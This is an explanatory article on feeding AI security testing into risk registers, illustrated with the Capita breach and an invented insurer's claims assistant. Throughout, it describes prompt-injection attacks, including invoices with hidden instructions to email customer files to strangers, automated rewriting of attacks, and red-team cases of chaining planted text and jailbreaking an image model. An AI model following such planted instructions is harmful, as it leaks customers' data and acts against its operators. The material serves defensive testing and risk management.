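# How security testing of AI systems feeds into AI risk registers

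## Risk registers, vulnerability assessments and why AI systems need both

A risk register is a list of risks that an organisation keeps up to date. Each entry records the risk's likelihood, impact, owner, treatment and status. The treatment is the decision to reduce, avoid, transfer (for example, by buying insurance) or accept the risk. A vulnerability assessment is an organised search for vulnerabilities in a system that produces a list of findings. The search may include scanning, in which a program compares the system with a catalogue of known flaws, or penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Red teaming is looser, with people or programs acting as an adversary and pursuing a harmful goal by any permitted route.

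Risk managers usually keep the register and report to the board, while security engineers or outside contractors run the tests and report to whoever runs the system. Companies did both long before they had language models, and much of the guidance on connecting the two comes from ordinary cybersecurity, particularly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a register template with twelve fields and describes how entries should move up from single systems to the whole enterprise.

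### The terms in one ordinary case

Capita is a British outsourcing company whose services include administering pensions for more than 600 schemes. In March 2023 an intruder took data on 6,656,037 people from its network. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes in some detail what Capita's own testers had told it before the attack. The case doesn't involve AI, which makes it useful for defining the basic terms.

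A threat is anyone or anything that could do harm. At Capita, it was an intruder with ransomware. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use to cause harm. Capita was vulnerable because domain administrators, the accounts with control over a whole section of the network, could log on to ordinary servers. Windows keeps a scrambled copy of a password, called a hash, on a machine where someone logs on, so an attacker who took over one ordinary server could steal an administrator's hash and use it to take over the rest.

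A finding is one documented test result. It records what the tester did, what happened, and the version and conditions tested. Capita had three findings on this weakness, dated 2 August 2022, 11 January 2023 and 13 February 2023. The last came from a retest of the first. A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. The testers recommended one control, tiered accounts. With tiered accounts, administrators can use their powerful account only on the machines that govern the network, and they have a second, weaker account for everything else.

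Risk analysis means estimating the likelihood and impact of an unwanted event. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within some period, and impact is the harm if it does. Knowing that a vulnerability exists isn't enough to estimate either. As Quinn and colleagues point out, a vulnerability does no harm until a threat exploits it, and the amount of harm depends on what it exposes. Capita's administrator flaw would have posed very little risk on a network that held no sensitive data.

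Inherent risk is the risk before any controls are counted, and residual risk is what remains after them. Since almost every organisation has some controls, Quinn and colleagues mostly speak of "current risk". Residual risk is easy to get wrong because the estimate depends on whether the controls work as described. Capita's monitoring team, for example, had a target of answering high-priority alerts within an hour. According to the ICO's press statement *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an alert went off within ten minutes of the breach on 22 March, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device. By then the intruder had software running inside the network. The team had been missing its targets badly for at least six months, so an estimate of residual risk based on the one-hour target would have been far too low.

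### What each process misses alone

Capita chose what to test without regard to where its worst losses could occur. It ran 139 penetration tests between March 2022 and March 2023, but none covered the systems that lost the data, because none of those systems met its criteria for a test. (According to the ICO's press statement, these systems were tested once, when they were new, but the fuller notice records that Capita never showed even that.) One subsidiary alone was processing pension data on more than 5.7 million people, and the ICO found no evidence that Capita had ever considered the sensitivity of such data when it decided what to test.

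The results were not passed in the other direction either. Each business unit managed its own tests. Capita told the regulator that a "holistic analysis" of the reports was impossible in such a federated business, although its own policy required every unit to send its reports to a central security office. One unit closed its copy of the administrator finding on 22 March 2023, the day the attack began, while another unit's copy was still open.

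A better test report would not have fixed this. The testers rated the weakness "high" in one unit and "medium" in another, but a director could not tell from either rating that the same weakness ran through the network holding millions of pension records. Testers see a system and its defects, while other people in the company know what an outage would cost or which customers would leave. A severity score, which rates how bad a vulnerability is technically, does not include that knowledge. A list of defects also has no place to record that someone reviewed a defect and decided to accept it. The ICO concluded that Capita had either failed to address the weakness or "assumed the risk for it", but could not tell which, and a risk register is meant to make that clear.

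The ICO claimed only that a fix before March 2023 would probably have been more likely if the findings had reached the whole company. Capita objected that it had run vulnerability scans on the affected units, and the ICO accepted that tiering a large network is complex and potentially costly. But Capita put the foundations of tiering in place during the recovery, so it is hard to argue that it could not have started earlier.

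A register filled in at a workshop has the opposite fault. It starts from what matters to the business, but its numbers are based on what the participants believe. The companion NIST report by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, lists common ways in which such beliefs go wrong. One is overconfidence, as when a firm is convinced that its users are too smart to fall for a phishing email. Another is groupthink, where nobody wants to be the only person to raise a worry. People also focus on risks that are fashionable or that they have read about recently. The report recommends collecting estimates from individuals separately to counter groupthink. This probably improves the opinions, but it adds no evidence. If nobody in the room has ever seen a given attack, their separate estimates will be no better informed. And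 a risk that nobody thinks to list is left out of all later analysis.

With AI systems, there is less evidence to support these opinions. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) says that historical data are lacking and tells teams to combine what data they have with expert judgement and experiments. Experts may be scarce too. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers interviewed five organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some were unaware of the AI in their own operations and its security risks, and the others knew of the risks but had nobody in-house who could assess them. Five clients of one consultancy in early 2024 are a thin sample, but they may well have been typical of that time.

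Testing is the obvious source of the missing evidence. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues say that the number of issues found in a formal assessment can help complete the likelihood column of the register. That number alone is not enough to complete the column, because it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit the weaknesses.

### Three properties of AI systems that strain the link

Capita neglected the link between its security tests and its risk register, though that link would have been simple to make. The administrator flaw was either present or absent, and a known change would remove it. Once a retest confirmed the change, Capita could close the finding.

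Much of an AI system still works like that. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls a weakness an AI vulnerability if it arises only because the system contains a machine-learning model, and a software vulnerability if it would exist anyway. AI products have plenty of software vulnerabilities in their databases, log-ins and permissions. Similarly, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), describes its guidance as a supplement to existing frameworks, not a replacement. That seems right for most of the system, but three properties of the model itself make the link harder to maintain.

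A language model can give different outputs for the same input because it normally draws each piece of its answer at random from a set of likely continuations. An identical email may get a harmless response many times and a harmful one the next. Testers therefore measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, where an ordinary test could often give a yes or a no. Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a tester makes *n* attempts and sees no success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in twenty, a single attempt misses the weakness 95% of the time, ten attempts still miss it about 60% of the time, and it takes roughly sixty to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Likewise, an attacker who sends sixty emails has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A report that an attack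 failed is of little use without the number of attempts.

Many weaknesses in AI systems have no patch. One is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. The model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of an email as one run of text, and nothing in its construction reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. By contrast, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which Quinn and colleagues use to show how threat and vulnerability fit together, exploited a single catalogued flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months before the outbreak. Further training can make a model better at ignoring planted instructions, but it is not guaranteed to bring the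 attack's success rate to zero. The organisation can be certain only of changes it makes around the model, such as removing a permission or requiring a person to approve an action. A finding of this sort can therefore seldom be closed in the register the way Capita's could have been, and some residual risk remains that needs an owner.

The third property is that behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model. Most companies that use a language model rent it, and the supplier decides when to replace one version with the next. The customer may be able to stay on an old version until the supplier retires it. A conventional software update alters particular functions, which its release notes can list, but a new model may respond a little differently to any input, including the attacks in last quarter's test report. Some of those attacks will have stopped working, and others may have started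 to work. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* says that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against, and lists an update of the underlying model as an occasion to reassess the risks. A likelihood based on a test therefore applies only to the version tested, and it can go out of date without anyone at the company having changed the system.

### The claims assistant and entry R-07

The following example, in which the company, system and figures are all invented, follows one risk from start to finish. An insurer runs a claims assistant, which is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It uses a language model to read incoming email and attachments. It can search customer files, send email to any address without approval, and approve payments of up to £500. The £500 limit is a control on payments, but there is no control on outgoing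 email.

Entry R-07 in the insurer's risk register reads "customer data leaves the company through the assistant". Before any testing, workshop participants scored this risk 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for impact.

On the scales of the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, likelihood 2 means "unlikely", a probability between 5% and 20%, and impact 4 is one step below catastrophic. The toolkit multiplies the two, so R-07 scores 8 out of a possible 25. That score covers a wide range of probabilities, because the top of the likelihood band is four times the bottom. The toolkit's table also doesn't give a period, so the insurer has to choose one (usually a year) to interpret the percentages.

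Of the two scores, impact is probably the more reliable. People who work in insurance know roughly how many customers they have and what information their files contain, and they can look at what happened elsewhere. Quinn and colleagues separate the primary impacts of a breach, such as the investigation and credit monitoring for victims, from later, secondary ones such as fines and lost contracts. Capita had both kinds. More than 260,000 people took up its offer of credit monitoring, and the ICO first proposed a fine of £45 million before settling at £14 million. Even after the facts of the breach were known, the figure for one part of its impact fell by about two-thirds.

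The likelihood score is harder to justify. Quinn and colleagues want each entry to describe a full scenario: who or what might act, by what event, through which weakness, on which asset and with what result. R-07 gives the asset and the result but not who would take the data or how, so the workshop had little on which to base a 2. For example, a sentence hidden in an attached repair invoice might make the assistant look up other customers' files and email them to a stranger. The permissions allow every step, but nobody can know from discussion alone whether the model would comply, or how often. A score of 2 amounts to a guess that it rarely would.

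To replace the guess, the insurer has to turn its listed risks into a test plan and run the tests. It then uses the findings to estimate likelihood and loss, ranks the findings by those estimates, and records them in the register entry. Based on the entry, it treats the risk, retests, and adds the retest result to R-07.

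## From listed risks to a test plan, and how gaps are found

A company can't test an AI system that it doesn't know it has, so a test plan should begin with an inventory. The inventory lists each system's purpose, its owner, the supplier and version of its model, the data it can read and the actions it can take. The data and actions are easy to leave out, but they determine most of what is worth testing. A list of software licences, for example, doesn't distinguish a model that drafts replies for a clerk to send from one that sends them itself.

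### Drawing one system and its attackers

The next step is to diagram one system from the inventory. Security engineers usually draw a data flow diagram, which has four types of element: external entities (people and systems on the outside), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Even a modest product has many of these elements. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagram of a small company's tool that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The diagram has 10 processes (3 of which use a language model), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

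The invented claims assistant is simpler. It consists of a program that opens attachments, the language model, and tools for searching customer files, sending email and approving payments. The people who send it email and the people it can write to are outside the system. The insurer should write the permissions next to the arrows, because the danger comes from how they combine. One arrow carries text from strangers into the model, another carries customer records into it, and a third leads from the model to any email address. Each arrow has a good business reason, but together they create a route for customer data to leave the company.

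*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 survey, proposes that every tool come with a declaration of its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. Those declarations would supply most of the labels for the diagram. Few companies are likely to have them, and a diagram drawn from memory may leave out a permission a developer added last month. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a program that can help by examining an agent's code without running it and recording where untrusted data enters, which checks guard an action, what privileges the code has and what external effects it can have. It can record only the privileges visible in the code, so someone still has to look up the permissions an administrator granted elsewhere.

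Analysts then ask what could go wrong at each element of the diagram. The best-known checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst would ask about information disclosure at the store of customer files, for instance. STRIDE is older than today's language models and has no obvious category for an invoice that contains instructions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools, and uses AI models to analyze the diagram and list the threats.

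No checklist guarantees that every threat will be found. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-specific methods to the market-report tool and compared the results with a standard list of ten weaknesses in language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The methods found different threats and gave limited support for finding threats from the software supply chain and from the way people use the system. The study covered only the processes that use a language model and the data flowing in and out of them. A study of one system at one company can't establish which method is best, but it does show that the choice of method affects which threats reach the test plan.

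The list of attackers should include what each one wants and what each can reach. A fraudster wants the claims assistant to approve a payment, while a data thief wants the customer files. Both need only an email address to start. A dishonest employee might want either and starts with more access. Harm can also come from someone with no bad intent, such as a claimant who forwards a long chain of messages and gets a reply that includes another customer's details. Claims handlers probably know more about the motives than security engineers do, which is a good reason to include business experts and end users in the risk team, as the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends.

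### Turning a register entry into a claim

R-07, the entry on customer data leaking through the assistant, doesn't specify an attacker or a method, so no test could prove it wrong. Testers need a claim about what the system does under stated conditions, and they need to know which result would contradict it.

Microsoft's AI red team has a format that helps with planning tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an ontology that breaks every attack into five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the paper's example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link (the technique). The weakness is that the model separates instructions from data poorly. The impact depends on the link,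 which might install malware or steal data.

R-07 fits the same format. The system is the whole assistant, including its tools, and the actor is an outsider who can only send email. The technique is an instruction hidden in a repair invoice. The two weaknesses are that the model may follow the instruction and that nothing restricts outgoing email. The impact is the one already in the register. The insurer can then write the claim that an outsider who can only send email cannot get the assistant to send one customer's data to somebody else. To test it, the testers put a fictitious customer record in a copy of the system, send the invoice and watch a mailbox they control. If the record arrives there, the claim is false.

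Testing can refute the claim with a single success but can never prove it. A claim that gives a rate is more useful, such as that the attack works less than one time in twenty. By the earlier arithmetic, sixty independent attempts without a success would support that claim at about the 95% level, but only for the attack the testers tried, because a differently worded invoice may succeed more often. The test can also refute the workshop's assumption that the model would rarely comply. It can't directly refute the likelihood score of 2 that the workshop based on that assumption, because the score also depends on whether anyone will try the attack.

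Much of Microsoft's format matches the scenario that Quinn and colleagues ask for in a register entry, so a test result can be filed under the right entry with little translation. The format also includes a procedure, the exact steps for repeating the attack, which is unnecessary in a register. The actor in Microsoft's format may be an ordinary user who encounters a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working backwards to the paths that lead to it. A company with a risk register has already identified impacts to start from.

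### Choosing attacks and controls from a catalogue

So far R-07 has one attack, which the insurer happened to think of. A catalogue of attacks can supply others. The main catalogue for AI is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the stages of an attack, such as gaining first access or taking data out. The entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams and researchers. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques.

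ATLAS describes what attackers do, but a defender also needs to know which controls to check. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report, links ATLAS techniques to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from which US federal agencies choose. Its central table has a row for each threat and a column for each of four parts of a system: the environment (network, computers and storage), the AI platform (the application and its supporting software), the model, and the data for training and tuning it. Each cell lists the relevant controls. Each row also describes the concern, names a related ATLAS technique and gives the risk that is likely to remain. In all, the report identifies 100 controls that AI may affect.

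The obvious row for R-07 is indirect prompt injection, which lists six controls: least privilege (giving a program only the permissions it needs), review of audit records, restrictions on who can change the system, protection against malicious code, monitoring, and input validation. All six are in the platform column and the model column is empty, which fits a weakness with no patch. Kressel and colleagues say the remaining risk is that the injected text can come from any data source that nobody controls, which limits what the controls can do.

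This row alone would give the insurer an incomplete plan. Human review of information flows, which would cover the assistant's unrestricted email, is listed under robotic process automation (software that does routine office tasks), not under prompt injection. The row on "excessive agency", meaning more permissions or autonomy than a system needs, also recommends human approval of actions. The insurer therefore has to look up what its assistant can do as well as the attack it fears.

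After selecting the controls, the assessors check them. *SAFE-AI* provides interview questions for each control. One is about what permissions plugins have and how the organisation keeps them from becoming excessive. Another is about how often the organisation runs penetration tests and what they cover. The expected answers are templates with blanks, so the plugin question produces a list of permissions and a description of a process. These answers are useful for checking the diagram, but an owner's description of a control is weak evidence that it works. To test that, someone has to try to get past the control. NIST's standard sets of controls include penetration testing only for high-impact systems, but Kressel and colleagues include it in their list for AI systems generally.

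The mapping dates from April 2025, and ATLAS has grown since. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a phase of work that ended in April 2026 and had agents as one of its main subjects. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. NIST has begun selecting its own SP 800-53 controls for AI, including a set for single agents, but as of October 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offers only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. For now, the insurer would do best to keep the *SAFE-AI* method and take the techniques from the current ATLAS.

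### Three kinds of gap

The insurer can now compare its register with its test results and the controls it relies on, which can reveal three kinds of gap. An untested risk is an entry in the register that no test has covered. An unlisted finding is a test result that matches no entry. An unproven control is one that somebody relied on when scoring a risk, without evidence that it works. The claims assistant has one of each, all invented for illustration.

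| Gap | In the claims assistant | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Untested risk | R-07: customer data leaves the company through the assistant. The likelihood of 2 comes from a workshop. | Send invoices with hidden instructions and count the successes. |
| Unlisted finding | A routine scan shows that the program that opens attachments is out of date and has a known flaw. No entry covers an attacker who takes over the server with a malicious file. | Add an entry with an owner, or widen an existing one. |
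| Unproven control | The £500 limit on payments. Nobody has tried to exceed it. | Request a payment of £501, then several smaller payments on one claim. |

The outdated program resembles a case from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues' team tested a video-processing AI product and found an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. An attacker might have exploited it with a specially made video file to reach internal resources. The flaw had nothing to do with the model. Workshop participants who are asked only what could go wrong with AI are unlikely to list such a risk, so the register has no entry for the finding.

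If the payment system itself rejects anything above the £500 limit, a few tests will show that, and the result should hold until somebody changes the system. If the limit is just a sentence in the model's instructions, it is only as reliable as the model, and an attacker may be able to persuade the assistant to ignore it. In either case, a limit on each payment doesn't prevent someone from making ten payments in a row.

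The insurer should match findings to the claims under each entry, with the actor and technique stated, and not to the entry's title. Suppose the testers ask the assistant directly for another customer's file, and it refuses every time. Someone going by the title might mark R-07 as tested, since the test was about customer data leaving through the assistant, even though the invoice route would still be untested. A result from an old version of the model should also count as a gap, at least until a retest.

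### What a supplier's tests can replace

The insurer rents its model, and the supplier has probably tested it far more than the insurer could. The supplier also has expertise and access to the model's internals that the insurer lacks. Developers often publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, results and known limits. It may report how often the model followed planted instructions, or what the developer's own red team found. Repeating general tests like these would be a poor use of the insurer's money.

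Kressel and colleagues treat most controls on a rented AI service as "hybrid": the customer inherits part of each from the provider and handles the rest. They want the customer to record exactly who is responsible for which part. For the claims assistant, the supplier can provide evidence about the model and the security of the servers that run it. The insurer can reuse this evidence if it concerns the version the insurer uses and the same safeguards were on during the tests. The insurer also needs to know how many attempts the testers made, for the reasons given earlier.

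The supplier cannot provide evidence about permissions, retrieved data or tools, because it doesn't control them. It cannot know that this assistant can email any address or what a search of the customer files returns. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks, and that attacks found by testing only a model may not work on the finished product. The 2026 survey of language-model vulnerabilities adds that short tests with a single prompt underestimate the risk from agents, many of whose failures appear only after several tool calls. A supplier may well run longer tests with its own tools, but those tools would differ from the assistant's and have different permissions and data.

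A supplier's bad test results are therefore more useful than its good ones. If the system card reports that the model often followed instructions hidden in documents, the insurer should assume the claims assistant will too unless its own tests show otherwise. A low reported rate might justify a smaller test for R-07, but the insurer still needs to run one because its invoices, instructions and tools could all change the result.

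### Dividing a limited budget

A register usually holds more risks than a company can test. The simplest rule is to test the highest-scoring risks first, but the tests are partly meant to check those scores. R-07's score is low only because the workshop guessed a low likelihood. With the impact fixed at 4, the score could be anywhere from 4 to 20, depending on the true likelihood. A risk that scores 12 based on several years of records may need testing less, since the result would probably leave its score unchanged.

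A better rule is to prefer tests whose results could change a decision. Entries with a high impact and a poorly supported likelihood should therefore come first, which puts R-07 near the top. Measuring how often the attack works without approval has little value if a manager has already decided to require approval for every outgoing email, but it may decide the question if the manager is hesitating because approvals would take up staff time. The time a test takes also matters. Requesting a payment of £501 takes a few minutes, so the insurer should do it whatever the score.

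Some attacks are relevant to several entries. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. In the claims assistant, instructions hidden in an attachment are a likely chokepoint, because both the fraudster and the data thief would use them. The same tests could therefore inform both the payments entry and R-07.

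The insurer can prioritize the remaining techniques using ATLAS's maturity labels, which show how much evidence there is that a technique works. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that separates mature threats from emerging ones. Starting with the mature ones is sensible on a small budget, although criminals may already be using a technique that is new to the catalogue. Bullwinkel and colleagues would also leave out attacks that require abilities the model lacks, such as instructions in an encoding it can't decode.

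However, a test plan built from known risks and known techniques will mostly find known problems. Different methods for finding threats produce different results, and ATLAS lists only techniques that somebody has already tried. Adding entries to the register helps only with risks that somebody can think of. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge in their table that existing tests for known vulnerabilities may be inadequate and that none of the controls they list can rule out an attack nobody has seen before.

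The usual reply is to reserve part of the testing for open-ended search. The insurer gives a red team a set number of days and a goal, such as getting money or customer data out of the assistant, but no list of techniques. The testers might find that the assistant trusts file names, or that an out-of-office reply can start a loop of emails. The results depend heavily on who does the testing, and one round is hard to compare with the next, so open-ended search can't replace the planned tests. There is no established figure for its share of the budget, but a new system with broad permissions should probably get more than one that has been through several rounds. If the testers keep finding problems that aren't in the register, the insurer should give them more time and reconvene the workshop to review the register.

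## How AI systems are tested and what a finding must record

Once the insurer has written down its claims, it has to choose how to test each one, usually by scanning, penetration testing, automated adversarial prompting or human red teaming. Each method misses weaknesses that another would easily find, so a company that relies on only one can get a clean report on a system that is easy to abuse.

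### Scanning software and model files

A scanner needs a list of the software on a machine, or enough access to compile the list itself. It compares each version number with a catalogue of known flaws and lists the matches, usually with severity scores. The insurer's scan found the outdated attachment program this way. A scan takes so little staff time that the insurer could run one every night. Most of the work comes afterwards, when somebody has to decide which matches matter, since some will be in components that the assistant never uses.

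Model files need a separate check because some of them can run code. Developers often save models as pickles, a Python format for storing program objects, and a pickle can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. A model downloaded from a stranger may therefore be a malicious program. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* suggests letting researchers keep using pickles during development, blocking them everywhere else, and converting production models to a safer format such as ONNX. The insurer rents its main model and never handles the file, so the check would apply only to smaller models on its own servers, such as one that helps to search documents.

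A scan finds only flaws that are already catalogued. It also doesn't test what the assistant does with its permissions, so a fully patched assistant that emailed customer files to anyone who asked would pass.

### Penetration testing the application

For a penetration test, the insurer provides a running copy of the application, some test accounts and written permission that sets the limits. The testers map the parts they can reach and try to break into each one. They might send a request straight to the payment service without going through the model, or use a junior clerk's account to open files that the clerk shouldn't see. They also look for unprotected development tools. MLflow, which developers use to track models, has no log-in by default, according to NVIDIA, and people often start Jupyter, a tool for running code in a browser, with the log-in switched off.

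The testers write a report with the steps for repeating each successful break-in. The work takes specialists days or weeks, so few companies are likely to commission a new test after every change.

This method works well on the parts around the model but poorly on the model itself. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026) argues that test suites designed for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, fail on AI. A single failed attempt would settle many ordinary tests but shows little about an AI model. In *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, Srivastava concludes that most AI systems need both an ordinary penetration test and tests of AI-specific behaviour. Srivastava's employer sells such tests, but the advice seems right.

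### Automated adversarial prompting

A program can repeat an attack far more often than a person would. Testers give the program a goal, a set of starting attacks, a connection to the system and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool for this. OWASP also lists Garak and Promptfoo among the open-source tools for generative AI.

For R-07, the program might start with a repair invoice that contains an instruction to email a customer's record. It rewrites the instruction in other languages, tones and encodings, sends each version to a copy of the assistant and records what happens. More elaborate strategies use a second language model to read each refusal and write the next attempt. A judge, often another language model, then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. This gives the testers a count of attempts and successes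 and a transcript of each attempt. From these they can estimate how likely the assistant is to fail, which Bullwinkel and colleagues give as one reason to test at scale.

Connecting the program to a system that works through email and attachments may take more work than running the tests. The model calls also cost money. If the assistant needs five calls to read an email, search the files and write a reply, a thousand attempts will take five thousand calls, plus the judge's calls. That is still much cheaper than paying a person to send a thousand invoices.

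The program's attacks tend to resemble the ones it started with. If it started only with invoices, it will probably never find a loop of out-of-office replies. A thousand versions of one invoice also provide less evidence than a thousand different attacks would, because they may all fail for the same reason. Srivastava advises using people to find planted documents and abuse of business rules, since automated tools are better at catching known attack patterns.

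### Human red teaming

Human red teamers need a goal, a set number of days, and rules about what they may touch. They can look for ways to combine weaknesses that seem harmless on their own. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, Microsoft's testers used a combination that a scanner's catalogue would not have included. They found the names of a product's internal functions, planted text that made the model write a script to run them, and used the script to extract private user data.

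Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One of the team's main lessons is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal numbers to calculate which change to an input will push the output towards the attacker's goal. They are expensive and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial suppliers don't give. Microsoft's testers got a model that reads images to produce illegal content by writing the request on top of a picture. The model usually refused the same request as ordinary text. The insurer should therefore try a plain sentence in an invoice before paying for anything more advanced.

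The team also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which runs a fixed set of test questions on several models. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they measure only harms that somebody has already defined. To study a newer harm, the testers connected a language model to speech software and tested whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. Automation lets the team test more, but people still choose which risks to test, design the attacks on whole systems and judge answers in specialised fields.

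Some failures happen without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. They have tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or talk about harming themselves. An insurer's assistant will receive emails from people in distress, so these tests are relevant to it even though they don't involve data theft.

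Human red teaming costs the most per attempt, and testers may have to read a great deal of disturbing material. It usually produces a few detailed attacks without measuring how often they succeed. Testers can measure how often a result occurs by repeating the same prompt, but few would want to do this for every attack. Microsoft's team, for example, sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand.

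The lessons come from one company's account of its own work. It gives no figures for how many attacks of each type succeeded or what each operation cost, so the claim about simple attacks relies mostly on the team's experience. A study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which the team cites, provides some outside support. They examined 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded a phishing detector and found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. The operations ended in 2024, and agents have since become much more capable, so the team's record is probably a better guide to methods than to what a current system will resist.

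### The AI Testing Guide and AISVS

Testers can use two OWASP publications as a starting point. The AI Testing Guide, first published in November 2025, contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. Several are relevant to R-07, including those for indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on an agent's behaviour and violations of plugin boundaries. Others cover bias, invented answers and over-reliance on AI, which a security team might otherwise leave out.

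Srivastava stresses that not every test applies to every system and that the guide doesn't replace a risk assessment. The insurer should choose tests based on its register and diagram. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work, so the tests may well change.

The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) instead lists what should be true of a secure system. OWASP has published version 1.0, with 12 chapters and 191 requirements, each of which a tester should be able to check. One requirement is that the credentials an agent uses to identify itself change on a schedule. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on agents includes human approval for high-impact actions, limits on how much an agent can run, checks on its authority while it is working, and a way to shut it down. The claims assistant sends email without approval,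 so if the insurer classes an email containing customer data as a high-impact action, a tester can find that the assistant fails the approval requirement without trying an attack.

AISVS has three levels. OWASP recommends level 2 for systems that process personal data and level 3 for high-assurance settings, including regulated industries. Insurance is regulated, so the claims assistant arguably fits both descriptions. The insurer has to decide how much assurance it needs, and AISVS provides no risk assessment method for making that decision.

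*C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)* requires developers to keep their attack prompts under version control and run them on every model update. Using the same attacks each time would let the insurer compare this quarter's results with last quarter's. The chapter is cited here from an English and Japanese copy that appears to be a draft, so the final wording may differ.

### Whether the model refuses and whether the system would block

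A model may refuse a request that the rest of the system would have carried out. According to an undated advisory from SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, testers often see a refusal and report that the system is secure without checking whether anything other than the model would have blocked the request. The advisory has no figures on how common this mistake is.

Suppose, for example, that the claims assistant's document search can open every customer's file, and the model's instructions are to open only the file for the claim it is handling. The testers send emails asking for another customer's file, and the model refuses every time. These refusals are some evidence about the model, but only its compliance protects the files. A better-written email or a model update could remove that protection.

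The insurer could instead have the system decide which files are available before the search runs. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) describes how to do this with Cedar, a language for writing access rules:

1. The application tells Cedar who is asking and what they want to do.
2. Cedar evaluates the rules without knowing which document is involved. What remains is a condition that any permitted document must meet, such as belonging to the customer who made the claim.
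3. The application turns the condition into a filter that the database can use.
4. The database applies the filter during the search, so only permitted documents reach the model.

To test this boundary, the testers should bypass the model and send the search tool the request that a manipulated model would send, using the assistant's credentials and asking for a second customer's file. They should also ask for a permitted file, because a broken search tool would return nothing in either case. SC Media recommends confirming that the block happens before the system assembles the text for the model. The testers therefore need to read the search tool's log as well as the assistant's reply, because a model can receive a file without mentioning it. The starter kit for testing language-model applications from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, has separate parts on output testing,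 which here means reading the assistant's replies, and component testing, which here means calling the search tool directly.

The filter also has to get the customer's identity from a source that an attacker can't change. If the model reads a claim number in an email and passes it to the filter, an attacker can put somebody else's claim number in the email. The database would apply the filter correctly and return the wrong file. The insurer should take the identity from its own record of the open claim, and its testers should try to change that identity from outside.

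Even a perfect filter would not remove all of R-07, because an instruction in an invoice could still make the assistant email the current claim's file to a stranger. The filter limits the data one attack can take to one customer's, rather than potentially every customer's. To stop the email, the insurer needs another control, such as approval before sending or a list of permitted addresses.

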